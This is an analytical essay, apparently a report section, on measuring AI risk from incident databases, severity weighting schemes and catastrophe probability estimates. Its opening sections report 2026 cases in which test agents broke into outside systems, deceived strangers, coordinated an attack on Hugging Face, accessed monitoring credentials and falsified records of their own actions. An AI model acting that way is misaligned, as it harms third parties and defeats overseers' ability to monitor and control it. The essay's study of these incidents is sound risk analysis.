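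Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, apparently in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run out of 35, and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs. The runs were not independent, because one agent left instructions and accounts that later agents found and used. AISI says that the 19 actions were not separate incidents and came mostly from one sustained effort by one agent.

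Other organisations disclosed similar events. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July. They occurred during misconfigured evaluations, some as early as April. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), a second testing organisation reported more cases involving models from Anthropic and OpenAI on the day AISI published its findings. Axios also reports that Meta has acknowledged that its models hacked real systems during testing.

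Systematic counts of such behaviour are rare. METR published a wider review of AI agents' behaviour in February and March 2026. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), a machine-generated summary, reports 44 incidents of misalignment, about 25 of which involved deception, and cheating in at least 16% of agents' successful runs on tasks that take eight hours or more. If the summary is accurate, the 16% is more useful than the incident counts because it is a rate, which researchers could compare with the rate for later models.

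### From these cases to the chance of a catastrophe

The 2026 cases disprove the claim that loss of control can produce no incidents before the first disaster. Such a disaster would require an AI system to act without authorisation, get past its containment measures, keep going despite people's efforts to stop it, and do enormous harm. OpenAI's agents did the first two. They also continued for a while without being caught, since OpenAI did not connect them with the Hugging Face attack until 20 July, nine days after it began.

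The cases also show that particular barriers can fail. Agents deceived strangers and organised a joint attack without being told to, which a sceptic could reasonably have doubted would happen before 2026. AISI writes that such deception had been largely theoretical until recently.

The cases don't provide the other half of the NRC's calculation, the probability that the remaining barriers would have failed too. For a nuclear reactor, engineers have a list of those barriers and failure rates for most of them, but nobody has a comparable model for AI agents. Four serious break-ins of this kind a year would therefore be consistent with very different risks of catastrophe. If 1 in 100 led to a catastrophe, the expected number of catastrophes would be 0.04 a year, close to the rate implied by the expert panel's 17% chance of a catastrophe from misalignment by 2030. If 1 in 100,000 did, it would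 be 0.00004 a year.

It is unclear which barrier stopped the attack on Hugging Face. METR reports that the attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, and that investigators don't know why so many ended then. We can learn little about the strength of defences from an attack that stops because the attackers run out of time. AISI's case is more informative, because a human reviewer rejected the harmful code and AISI shut down all the runs within an hour of its security alert. But AISI also says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people's vigilance, which might not stop a more capable agent.

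The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions that METR wants investigators to answer after such incidents, including which safeguards were active and whether the agent would have gone further in other circumstances. The answers would help narrow down the missing probability, but METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

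The test conditions make the inference harder still. OpenAI and AISI both weakened or switched off safeguards to measure what the models could do. AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access and didn't tell them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs it misconfigured the task, so agents wrongly believed they couldn't solve it within the rules. At OpenAI, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board came from a group of 198 tasks that none of its models had ever solved. These conditions probably made unauthorised behaviour much more common than in ordinary use, and AISI sees no clear sign of similar activity outside tests.

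Even so, ordinary use involves far more runs. If a run in ordinary use were 100,000 times less likely to involve an unsanctioned action than one of AISI's 122 runs, and people started a billion runs a year, about 800 of them would still involve such an action. So a low rate per run would not by itself be reassuring, although most of the 800 would presumably do little harm.

Companies' products also have safeguards that were absent from the tests. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) claims that the guardrails on its public systems would have detected the attack as unsafe. This is plausible and, if true, makes the same attack much less likely with a public product. But OpenAI was assessing its own product after the event, and detecting an attack does not necessarily stop it, as the alert of 27 June showed.

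The guardrails may also fail together with other barriers, like the generator and the pump in the same basement. Axios reports that the agents that broke into OpenAI's systems could read stored credentials for its security monitoring tool. An intruder with such credentials might be able to interfere with the monitoring. An analyst who assumed that the isolation and the monitoring fail independently, and so multiplied their failure rates, could then badly underestimate the risk of both failing.

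The agents attacked Hugging Face in order to pass a test, so someone who worries about AI systems that seek power for themselves could regard the incident as only loosely related to that danger. The counterargument is that a system can cause a disaster by pursuing a harmless aim with enough persistence. OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began to collect access and credentials that might be useful to the group. This is some evidence that agents can drift from a narrow goal towards acquiring resources useful for many purposes, but it comes from a setting where those resources could also help them get a better score.

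The cluster of disclosures in July and August is weak evidence that such behaviour suddenly increased. Some of Anthropic's breaches dated from April, but the company disclosed them only after the Hugging Face attack became public. AISI has started to audit its past evaluations for similar unnoticed behaviour. More cases will probably emerge as other developers do the same, even if agents behave no worse than before.

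### Dangers that may give little warning

Some disasters could happen without visible precursors. A person who wanted to release an engineered virus might need only one successful attempt, and the earlier steps would mostly happen in private. An AI developer could see some of those steps, such as repeated requests for dangerous information, but the public would not. Precursors are most useful when a disaster requires many steps and somebody can observe each one.

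Unlike a faulty pump, an AI agent might also behave differently when watched and become better at hiding the steps. METR found that OpenAI's agents had researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained successful falsifications, all small. One of the investigators, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, argued that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last one we get.

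That is possible, but no one can check it at present. Attempts at concealment could fail, and developers are adding monitoring that should catch more of them. Even so, if recorded break-ins fall while models become more capable, the cause might be better safeguards or better concealment, and no one could tell which from the count alone.

### How incident databases treat precursors

Databases of AI incidents can include precursors, but their rules make many of them hard to find there. AIID accepts a near harm if something outside the system stopped it, so the harmful code that a human maintainer rejected should qualify. The Hugging Face attack should qualify as an actual harm. The warning signs of May and June probably would not qualify, because AIID's editors normally leave out errors that stay inside testing. Most of those signs became public only because OpenAI published them after the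 attack.

Cases that do qualify would add very little to the count. AIID could reasonably enter an attack by 700 agents as one incident. McGregor and colleagues also proposed that events with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI systems as a known incident be classed as "variants" and share its number. If agents of the same kind then broke into ten more companies, the number of incidents might not change, although the rate of precursors would have risen sharply. Anyone applying the NRC's method would have to count the variants as well.

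According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, incidents before an AI system's deployment have never made up more than a few per cent of a year's total in its incident tracker. The break-ins of 2026 mostly happened in tests, some of them with models never released to the public. If the most serious precursors occur in tests, they come from a part of AI development that the incident record hardly covers.

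Severity ratings could push these cases further down. Because the tracker rates only actual harm, the attempt to insert harmful code into a public project would probably get a "negligible" rating in every category, below a fraud that cost one family its savings. The rating for the Hugging Face attack would depend largely on what the intrusion cost the company. AISI instead assessed each of its 19 actions by its potential to cause harm. The NRC similarly ranks a failed gasket by the probability of a meltdown, even though nobody was hurt.

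## Does weighting incidents by severity correct the ranking?

An incident count gives a corrected court filing the same weight as a plane crash. Giving worse incidents more weight addresses this and can change the ranking a great deal, but the result depends on how the analyst turns severity into numbers. Weighting also can't change the score of a risk that has no incidents.

### One year of incidents, ranked in four ways

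Suppose a database covers four risks over one year, with all figures invented. Severity levels follow the expert panel's scale, from 1 for negligible to 5 for catastrophic. Risk D has no incidents, but a single one would cost about $100 billion.

| Risk | Incidents | Level of each | Loss from each | Sum of levels | Mean level | Sum of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 2 | $100,000 | 600 | 2 | $30 million |
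| B | 10 | 3 | $10 million | 30 | 3 | $100 million |
| C | 1 | 4 | $1 billion | 4 | 4 | $1 billion |
| D | 0 | none | none | 0 | undefined | $0 |

Ranked by number of incidents, the order is A, B, C, D. Adding up the severity levels gives the same order, because A's 300 incidents total 600 points, while C's single disaster adds only 4. Ranking by mean severity level reverses the first three to C, B, A and leaves D unranked, since it has no incidents to average. Ranking by total loss also gives C, B, A, with D last at zero.

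The mean level and the sum of losses rank A, B and C in the same order only because of the numbers in this example. If A had 30,000 incidents instead of 300, its losses would be $3 billion, the largest of the three, but its mean level would still be 2, the lowest.

Suppose the analyst assumes a 2% chance each year of D's $100 billion loss, and expects the other three risks to do as much harm next year as they did this year. D's expected loss is 0.02 × $100 billion, or $2 billion, so D moves from last place to first. If the chance were below 1%, D would fall behind C, and if it were below 0.1%, D would fall behind B as well. The incident record doesn't contain this probability, so the analyst has to get it from another source.

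C's rank is also unreliable, because it depends on one incident. If such an incident happens once every two years on average, about 61% of years will have none. In those years C has no losses and ties with D for last place.

### Why adding severity levels hides the largest losses

Each step up the scale in this example multiplies the loss by 100, so the loss from a level 4 incident is 10,000 times as large as the loss from a level 2 incident. Adding the levels treats it as only twice as bad. C would need 151 incidents to overtake A on the sum of levels, and they would cost $151 billion, compared with $30 million for A.

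Averaging the levels causes the same problem within a category. A category with 99 incidents at level 2 and one at level 5 has a mean level of 2.03, which corresponds to a loss of about $115,000, but its average loss is about $1 billion. The mean level makes this category look much milder than B, even though B's average loss is 100 times smaller.

An analyst can instead use weights that grow by a constant multiple at each level. The table shows the weighted totals for different multiples, with a level 2 incident given a weight of 1.

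| Multiple per level | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 300 | 50 | 25 | A, B, C |
| 12 | 300 | 120 | 144 | A, C, B |
| 20 | 300 | 200 | 400 | C, A, B |
| 100 | 300 | 1,000 | 10,000 | C, B, A |

All four multiples preserve the order of the levels, so we can't choose between them from the levels alone. For money, we can base the multiple on actual losses. The estimate is rough if the analyst knows only the level, since level 4 on the panel's scale runs from $100 million to $10 billion. For a harm like loss of privacy, choosing the multiple means deciding how many minor violations are as bad as one severe one, which is a moral judgement. D's total is zero in every row.

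### AI Harmonics

One way to avoid choosing a multiple is to use only the order of severities. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) does this with 816 annotations of incidents in the AIAAIC repository. A group of experts made the annotations in March and April 2024. Each annotation links an incident to a type of harm, actual or potential, and to a group of people or organisations that it harmed. An incident could have several annotations.

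The researchers ranked nine groups from least to most severe. They then calculated a score, which they call AIH, for each category of harm. They define it as the area under a curve, but it works out as

AIH = Σ fⱼ × (j − ½) / M,

where M is the number of groups, j is a group's rank, and fⱼ is the share of the category's annotations that involve that group. In words, the score is the average rank of the groups harmed, minus a half, divided by nine. If half of a category's annotations involved the group with rank 6 and half the group with rank 7, the score would be (6.5 − 0.5) / 9, or 0.67.

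Political and economic harm scored highest, at 0.85. Physical and psychological harm tied for second at 0.73, and financial and business harm came last at 0.51. Vei and colleagues conclude that political and physical harms need urgent mitigation.

But the severity in this score belongs to the group, and the incident itself has none. From least to most severe, the order is:

1. artists and content creators
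2. subjects
3. businesses
4. investors
5. workers
6. users
7. vulnerable groups
8. government
9. the general public

An annotation for a user's death therefore gets rank 6, while one for a nuisance to passers-by gets rank 9. Investors rank above "subjects", who are people such as patients, students and immigrants whom a system targets and who have little control over it.

The order of the groups largely explains why political harm came first. Its score of 0.85 corresponds to an average rank of about 8.2, so most of its annotations must involve the government or the general public, the two groups at the top of the list. If the researchers had reversed the list, political harm would have scored 0.15, the lowest of the nine categories, and financial harm would have come first with 0.49.

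Vei and colleagues call their order illustrative and invite users to substitute their own. They also calculated the lowest and highest scores each category could get under any order. The range for both political and physical harm was 0.13 to 0.86.

They argue that the ranking is nevertheless robust, because it barely changed when they swapped neighbouring groups at random. Even after five swaps, the rank correlation with the original ranking was at least 0.97, where 1 means an identical order. But nine groups make 36 pairs, and five swaps between neighbours can reverse at most five of them. The test therefore shows that the ranking survives small disagreements about severity, but not that it would survive larger ones, such as the view that harm to patients is worse than harm to governments.

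The score also ignores how often a category occurs, because it uses only shares within the category. A category with a single annotation, for harm to the general public, would score 0.94, while one with 300 annotations, all for harm to users, would score 0.61. In the actual data, human rights and civil liberties had the largest numbers (40 annotations for vulnerable groups and 39 for users) but tied for sixth place out of nine. The researchers intended this, since they wanted to find categories in which harm is concentrated at the severe end. That is a legitimate aim, but the score doesn't show which category causes the most harm.

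They suggest that others could apply the formula to the MIT tracker, using its severity levels instead of the groups. In the example above, this gives A a score of 0.3, B 0.5 and C 0.7. The order is the same as for the mean level, and D again has no score.

Similarly, the researchers left the environment out of the list of groups that AI can harm because it was missing from the annotations they received. A reader who sees only the final ranking wouldn't know that anything was missing.

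Vei and colleagues also tested the effect of incomplete data by deleting up to 80% of the annotations at random. The highest and lowest categories stayed the same. But random deletion leaves each group's share roughly unchanged, so the test doesn't account for incident databases missing some kinds of harm far more often than others.

### CORTEX

Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, keep frequency in the score. Their framework is meant to help companies and auditors decide which weaknesses of an AI system to deal with first. They used the incident types that appear most often in AIID to define and score 29 groups of technical vulnerabilities, such as discriminatory outcomes, leaks of personal data and prompt injection, in which someone manipulates a model through the text it receives. They report sorting all of AIID's more than 1,200 incidents into these groups by hand, but the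 numbers in their table add up to only 624.

Each group gets a likelihood (L) from 0 to 5 and an impact (I) of up to 5. The likelihood comes from the group's rank by number of incidents, so it is the incident count in another form. The impact is a judgement based on the type of harm, the people exposed and the legal consequences. Physical harm gets a 5, for example, and made-up output gets a 3. With the settings behind the published scores, the two numbers combine as

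U = 1 − e^(−3 × L × I / 25).

The final score is 35% U and 65% "modifiers", which describe the system's setting, such as how sensitive its use is and how good its safeguards are. The modifiers add about 0.44 to the score for a general-purpose chatbot, and their default values would add about 0.60 for facial recognition in public surveillance. This helps to compare one system with another, but the published scorecard uses the same modifiers for all 29 groups, so the groups' order depends only on likelihood times impact.

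That product causes a problem at the bottom of the list. "Feedback loop abuse", which includes recommendation systems that drive users towards more extreme content, had an impact of 4 but only three incidents. That count was low enough to give it a likelihood of 0, so the product was also 0, and it tied for last place with a vulnerability whose impact was only 2. With a likelihood of 1, it would have come 24th out of 29. Muhammad and colleagues write that rare or emerging risks may get a likelihood of 1 or 2, so the zero may be an oversight. But any method that multiplies severity by a frequency taken from the record will give zero to a risk with no recorded incidents, however severe.

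The curve doesn't help severe risks either, because it flattens as L × I increases. U rises by 0.45 when L × I goes from 0 to 5, but by only 0.04 when L × I goes from 20 to 25. Muhammad and colleagues incorrectly say that the curve makes the score rise disproportionately when likelihood and impact are both high.

They also ran simulations to capture tail risk, recalculating the score many times with likelihood and impact varied by up to 10% in either direction and small changes to the modifiers. For discriminatory outcomes, the top-ranked group, 90% of the simulated scores were below 0.783, compared with a basic score of 0.770. This shows how much the score changes when its inputs are slightly wrong. It has little to do with tail risk, because an impact of 4 never rises above 4.4 and a likelihood of 0 remains 0.

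The CORTEX catalogue lists more than 120 specific vulnerabilities, including some that the researchers expect to emerge, but they scored only those for which they had incident data. They acknowledge that the incident databases have underreporting and geographic and sectoral bias, and that the impact ratings rely heavily on expert judgement. An auditor could still use CORTEX as a checklist for a deployed chatbot, but its ranking of AI risks is mostly an incident count combined with a judgement about severity.

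### How reliable are the severity labels?

Any severity weighting also depends on labelling the incidents correctly. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small test of how well people agree on the labels. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently read the reports on 10 incidents and rated each incident for 10 types of harm, which produced 100 pairs of ratings. Their agreement, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, was 0.31. Values from 0.21 to 0.40 are conventionally called "fair", the third-lowest of six grades.

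To calculate this statistic, analysts square the difference between the two ratings in each pair, so a disagreement of one level counts as 1, of two levels as 4 and of three levels as 9. They then compare the average with what they would expect if each reviewer had given the same set of ratings in random order:

kappa = 1 − (average squared difference observed / average squared difference expected by chance).

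Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A kappa of 0.31 means that the squared differences were 69% as large as expected by chance.

Reviewers can agree on most ratings and still have a low kappa. Suppose two reviewers each rate 95 of 100 cases "negligible" and five "substantial", but never rate the same case "substantial". They agree on 90% of the cases, yet their kappa is slightly below zero. Something similar may have happened in the pilot, because most incidents probably cause only a few of the 10 types of harm, so many of the ratings may have been "negligible". But the reviewers would then have disagreed mainly about the cases in which there was harm to rate, and a severity weighting depends on those cases.

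The sample was also very small. The 100 pairs came from only 10 incidents, so one confusing report could affect ten pairs, and two other reviewers might have agreed much more or much less. MIT chose at least one incident from each of its seven risk domains, so the sample didn't have the same mix of incidents as the database. The result is a reason to doubt the labels, but 0.31 is not a precise estimate of their reliability.

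MIT also tested eight language models, including the one that labels incidents for the tracker. The two reviewers had rated the incidents separately, then discussed their disagreements and settled on consensus labels. Several models agreed with these labels at least as well as the reviewers had originally agreed with each other. MIT takes this as a sign that models can approach the reliability of experts. But the comparison favours the models, because a consensus is likely to contain fewer errors than one person's first attempt and is therefore easier to match. The reviewers' original agreement was also only "fair", so a model that equals it has reached only that level. MIT plans to run a larger study and then relabel the whole database.

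The effect of a labelling error depends on the weighting. Suppose an analyst knows only the levels in the example and converts them to losses of $100,000, $10 million and $1 billion. If C's single incident should have been at level 3, its loss is $10 million and C drops from first place to third, behind B and A. For A to overtake B, only eight of A's 300 incidents need to have been one level too low:

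(292 × $100,000) + (8 × $10 million) = $109.2 million.

Suppose instead that a fifth of A's labels are wrong, about the same share as in Mylius's spot checks, with 10% of labels one level too low and 10% one level too high. These errors leave A's mean level unchanged but understate its total cost. The 30 incidents that should be at level 3 cost $300 million, so A's true total is about $324 million instead of $30 million.

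The sum of levels hardly changes in any of these cases. Eight corrected labels raise A's total from 600 to 608, and the order stays the same. Errors have little effect on the sum because one level more or less makes so little difference, but the sum hides large losses for the same reason.

People could correct part of the problem by reviewing every incident at level 4 or 5, since there are few of them, and looking up the actual losses. Finding the eight wrong labels among A's 300 would be harder. MIT notes that language models tend to cluster their ratings in a narrow band. If a model avoids the top levels, its errors will mostly understate the worst incidents.

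### Risk matrices and the case for ordinal scales

Safety managers have used ordinal ratings of risk for decades, usually in a risk matrix, a table that assigns a priority such as low, medium or high to each combination of frequency and severity categories. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed mathematically how such tables can mislead. A typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. It can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, or a higher rating to the smaller risk. If severe events are rarer than mild ones, decisions based on the matrix can be worse than random ones.

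Suppose, in the example, that "high" frequency means at least 100 incidents a year and "high" severity means level 4 or above. A risk that is high on one measure and low on the other gets a medium priority, and one that is low on both gets a low priority. A, C and D are then all medium, although their expected losses are $30 million, $1 billion and (with the assumed 2% chance) $2 billion. B is low, although its expected losses are more than three times A's.

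Cox's proof of the "worse than random" result used a similar table with two categories on each side. Suppose frequency and severity always add up to 0.75, any value above 0.5 is high, and the size of a risk is frequency times severity. A risk with a severity of 0.4 and a frequency of 0.35 is low on both, and its size is 0.14. A risk with a severity of 0.7 and a frequency of 0.05 is rated medium, but its size is only 0.035. Under these assumptions, every medium risk is smaller than every low risk, so a manager who followed the matrix would get every comparison between the two wrong. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats a more practical example from Cox, in which a matrix based on a US military standard reverses the order of two fuel-leak hazards.

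It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested it with Canadian data on 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit. The more severe infections were much rarer, as Cox's argument requires. The matrix still put the real infections in the right order, although its "low" category contained risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. The researchers found reversals only after they added invented infections to fill gaps in the data. They conclude that the problem is real but had limited practical effect in this case.

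However, their test depends on how much worse they judged each severity level to be than the one below, a judgment they had to make even with good data on frequency. To calculate the "true" size of each risk, they assumed that each level was ten times as bad as the one below. By that measure, the risk from the Epstein–Barr virus, which is common and usually mild, was 90, compared with 0.1 for HIV. If each level were 100 times as bad, the figures would be 900 for Epstein–Barr and 1,000 for HIV, and HIV would be the larger risk.

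This is also the best argument for ordinal scales. Vei and colleagues point out that people may readily agree that a financial loss is worse than a minor inconvenience and less bad than a bodily injury, without agreeing on the size of the differences. A ranking in dollars would then rest on invented numbers that look more exact than the judgements behind them. Matrices are also quick to use. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* recommends them for directing managers' attention to the most significant issues, including new concerns that incidents have revealed. Vatanpour and colleagues defend them on similar grounds, as long as the results inform decisions and don't replace them.

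The defence works for sorting risks into rough groups and for starting a discussion, but it doesn't justify arithmetic on the levels. According to the international standard that Vatanpour and colleagues quote, one limitation of risk matrices is that users can't aggregate risks, because no particular number of low risks is equivalent to a medium one. Adding up severity levels assumes such an equivalence. Like people who convert the levels into dollars, people who add or average them have chosen a set of weights, but they may not realise it.

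Some risks can be ranked without weights. If one risk has at least as many incidents as another when we count those at or above each level, it has done at least as much harm whatever the multiple. For example, if A had 12 incidents at level 3 as well as its 300 at level 2, it would be worse than B on any reasonable weighting. In the original example, no two of A, B and C can be ranked this way. A has the most incidents overall, B has the most at level 3 or above, and only C has one at level 4, so their order depends on the multiple.

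### A risk with nothing to weight

Better labels and a well-chosen multiple would improve the order of A, B and C, but they would give D no value, because a severity weight applies to incidents and D has none.

Statisticians sometimes avoid zeros by adding a small amount, such as half an incident, to every category. At $100 billion per incident, this would give D a loss of $50 billion for the year, far more than any other category. The figure would be the same for any other $100 billion disaster with no recorded incidents, however far-fetched, as would an upper bound from the rule of three.

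A risk matrix is more flexible here than a formula based on the incident record, because the person filling it in can rate D "very rare" and "catastrophic" before any incident has occurred. Rating D "very rare" is a judgement about its probability, as was the analyst's assumption of 2%. The analyst's figure is easier to challenge, because anyone who thinks the chance is closer to 0.5% can see that D would then have an expected loss of $500 million and rank below C.

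## How should a risk with few or no incidents be weighed against a frequent one?

Researchers estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened mainly from expert surveys, forecasting tournaments, models of the steps that lead to a harm, and tests of what AI systems can do. Their estimates can differ by factors of hundreds, so any rule for weighing a rare disaster against a frequent harm has to rely on a very uncertain probability.

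### Where the probabilities come from

Expert elicitation means asking specialists for their probabilities in a structured way, as the Delphi study did. The study's forecasts end in late 2030, so events will partly test them. The panel gave 18 risks a 10% or higher chance of catastrophe. If each had exactly a 10% chance and they were independent, the probability of no catastrophe by then would be 0.9¹⁸, or 15%. But Saeri and colleagues warn that the outcomes are probably correlated. If a common cause would bring about either all 18 catastrophes or none, the probability of none would be 90%. Five years without a catastrophe would therefore be evidence against the panel's estimates, but it is unclear how strong that evidence would be.

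A forecasting tournament rewards people for accurate predictions. Recent work on AI risk, such as *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), still uses results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022. AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events, spent months trying to persuade each other. Organisers can score short-term predictions against events, but not predictions about human extinction by 2100, so for such questions they rewarded participants for correctly predicting one another's forecasts. This encourages effort, but it measures agreement among participants rather than the accuracy of their forecasts.

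Scenario models break a disaster into steps that may be easier to estimate. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use four factors to calculate the risk from people who misuse AI:

expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability that an attempt passes every step × harm from a success.

Suppose that 10 groups each make two attempts a year to cripple a payment system. Each attempt has a 10% chance of breaking in, then a 5% chance of spreading unnoticed, then a 2% chance of destroying the backups. The expected number of successes is 20 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.002 a year, or one every 500 years on average. If a success costs $500 billion, the expected loss is $1 billion a year. If AI doubled the chance of passing each of the three steps, the expected loss would rise eightfold to $8 billion a year.

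Murray and colleagues estimate the risk without AI, then what AI adds. Experts give a most likely value and a range for each factor, and a computer draws from these ranges many times to produce a range for the total. Because few people know both AI and the relevant field, the researchers also try language models as estimators, after comparing them with human experts.

Capability tests provide some of the inputs. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a companion paper, uses AI systems' results on two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench, to indicate how much AI would help attackers. Murray and colleagues also describe work on biological risk that starts from a hypothetical test result, in which AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering undergraduates who could make a pathogen as complex as influenza. The question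 is how much more likely a lone terrorist would then be to cause an epidemic.

Researchers can repeat a capability test, and they can compare some early steps in a scenario, such as the number of attempted attacks, with real data. They can also check a model's total against events. Murray and colleagues note that if a model predicted a tenfold rise in damage and yearly losses showed no effect, reviewers could easily re-examine it. But the models are hard to validate because little data exists on harm from AI. Biological weapons are a partial exception, because the lack of attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on their frequency.

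A model also covers only the scenarios that somebody thought of. *Dark Speculation* (2025) points out that anticipating every plausible pathway to extreme harm is difficult, and a pathway missing from a model adds nothing to its total. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which draws on a workshop about these methods, reports that scenarios have become more sophisticated, but that researchers have few methods for assigning probabilities to them or comparing their importance.

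Errors in the step probabilities also multiply. Suppose each of the three probabilities in the payment example is equally likely to be three times too high or three times too low. The true expected loss could be as low as $37 million or as high as $27 billion. It has an even chance of being $333 million or less, but its average is $4.6 billion.

A planner who compares expected losses needs the average across possible levels of risk, because the less likely cases in which the risk is high can account for most of the expected loss. Bates argues in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* that averages mislead when uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. He prefers to say that the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI is more likely than not to be below 3%, which may better describe the most likely situation.

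### How far apart the estimates are

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor discuss the results of a 2022 forecasting tournament in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%, while three quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less. Few participants changed their minds, even though they could earn money by persuading others.

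Lohn cites a study with an even larger gap, in which a "concerned" group put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 25% and a sceptical group put it at 0.1%. The concerned group pointed out that more intelligent species had driven less intelligent ones extinct, and was more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. The sceptics expected sweeping changes to happen slowly and doubted that such arguments were useful. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports a similar split among public figures, with estimates of about 10–25% from the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and less than 0.01% from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, though they may not have been estimating the same outcome or period.

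It is unclear why specialists give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people who already believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers. They would give more weight to the forecasters, because past research found that people trained in forecasting predict better than specialists. But forecasters earned their reputation on questions such as elections and wars, where it helps to know how often similar things have happened. Relying on past frequencies could make them underestimate a technology with few precedents. Nobody can yet test which group's estimates of extinction risk are more accurate.

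The Delphi panel's estimates are even further from the tournaments', but the two used different thresholds for a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues cite tournament estimates of 0.01–0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, with a threshold of 800 million deaths. The panel's estimate was 21.5% for dangerous capabilities alone, with a threshold of one million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

This difference could explain much of the gap. If the number of deaths follows a Pareto distribution, a disaster 800 times as large is about 55 times rarer with a tail index of 0.6, and 800 times rarer with an index of 1. The panel's 21.5% is 61 to 2,150 times the tournament figures. Nobody has measured the index for AI disasters, so the calculation shows only that the two groups might disagree much less than the raw numbers suggest.

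### The case against using these probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasts of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide public policy. They think a forecaster could try to convince a sceptic with past observations, a theory or a good record of predictions, but that none of these works for existential risk from AI.

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, known as a reference class. Extinction from AI has no such class. Some forecasters have tried using animal extinctions or the industrial revolution as one, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that neither shows whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, adds that a trend in the deaths AI has caused so far would describe only current AI.

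The risk of an event that has never been observed can sometimes be estimated from theory and from smaller events. No asteroid has caused a global catastrophe in human history, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. They can also calculate how much energy an impact would need to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable model for AI, because the main unknowns are how the technology will progress and how people will govern it.

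This leaves personal judgement, but a forecaster's good record is almost no evidence that their estimates of very small probabilities are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always states the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet showing reliably that this person was less accurate would take around 100 million forecasts with the logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score, two standard measures of accuracy. The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to an event that then happens, so uncertain forecasters have a reason to err on the high side.

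Narayanan and Kapoor object partly on democratic grounds. They hold that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that restricts the open release of AI models has to justify the decision to those who lose from it, and a risk estimate with no method behind it is a poor justification. They still want governments to act on AI risk, but through policies that suit a wide range of estimates and do good even if the risk is negligible. They also support forecasts of AI milestones, such as economic effects, because people can check them within a reasonable time.

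### Acting without a reliable number

The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) that risk managers can't avoid imprecise and contested probabilities when they have to choose and doing nothing is one of the options. On the evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the booster seals, argued for hours that the cold made a launch too dangerous, though they had no large trials to cite. Thiokol's managers first recommended a delay, but overruled the engineers after NASA officials objected.

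A government that ignores a risk is also assuming a probability for it. If it has no probability estimate for a $1 trillion disaster and therefore gives priority to a guaranteed loss of $1 billion a year, it is acting as if the disaster had less than a 0.1% chance of happening each year. That may be correct, but the government needs a reason for it, just as it would for a figure of 1%. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that an analyst who relies only on observed frequencies may even assume a probability of zero.

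The two sides also disagree about who has to prove their case. Price borrows a comparison from the philosopher Heather Douglas. An emergency department accepts many false alarms because missing a heart attack is worse, while a criminal court lets some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is worse. Narayanan and Kapoor treat restrictions on AI rather like a conviction, so the people who want them have to justify their numbers. Price treats warnings of extinction more like chest pain, so those who dismiss them have to be very sure. A government could meet both standards by following Casper and colleagues' proposal to adopt process rules now and leave substantive limits until there is better evidence.

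In a comment under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, one reader objects that the uncertainty also applies to the essay's own claims. The essay says that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk, but it is hard to see how anyone could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. The essay's main argument is also less convincing for smaller catastrophes, such as a $100 billion cyberattack, because insurers' data provide at least a rough reference class for them.

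Lohn would keep asking experts for probabilities, but would also ask separately how strong the evidence is for the catastrophe and how strong it is against it. In his example, you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Your "belief" in rolling a star is 1/6, because you know of one star. The "plausibility" of a star is 4/6, because every side except the two blanks has or could still have a star. The gap between the two numbers represents your ignorance. You might estimate the probability at 1/3 from the sides you have seen.

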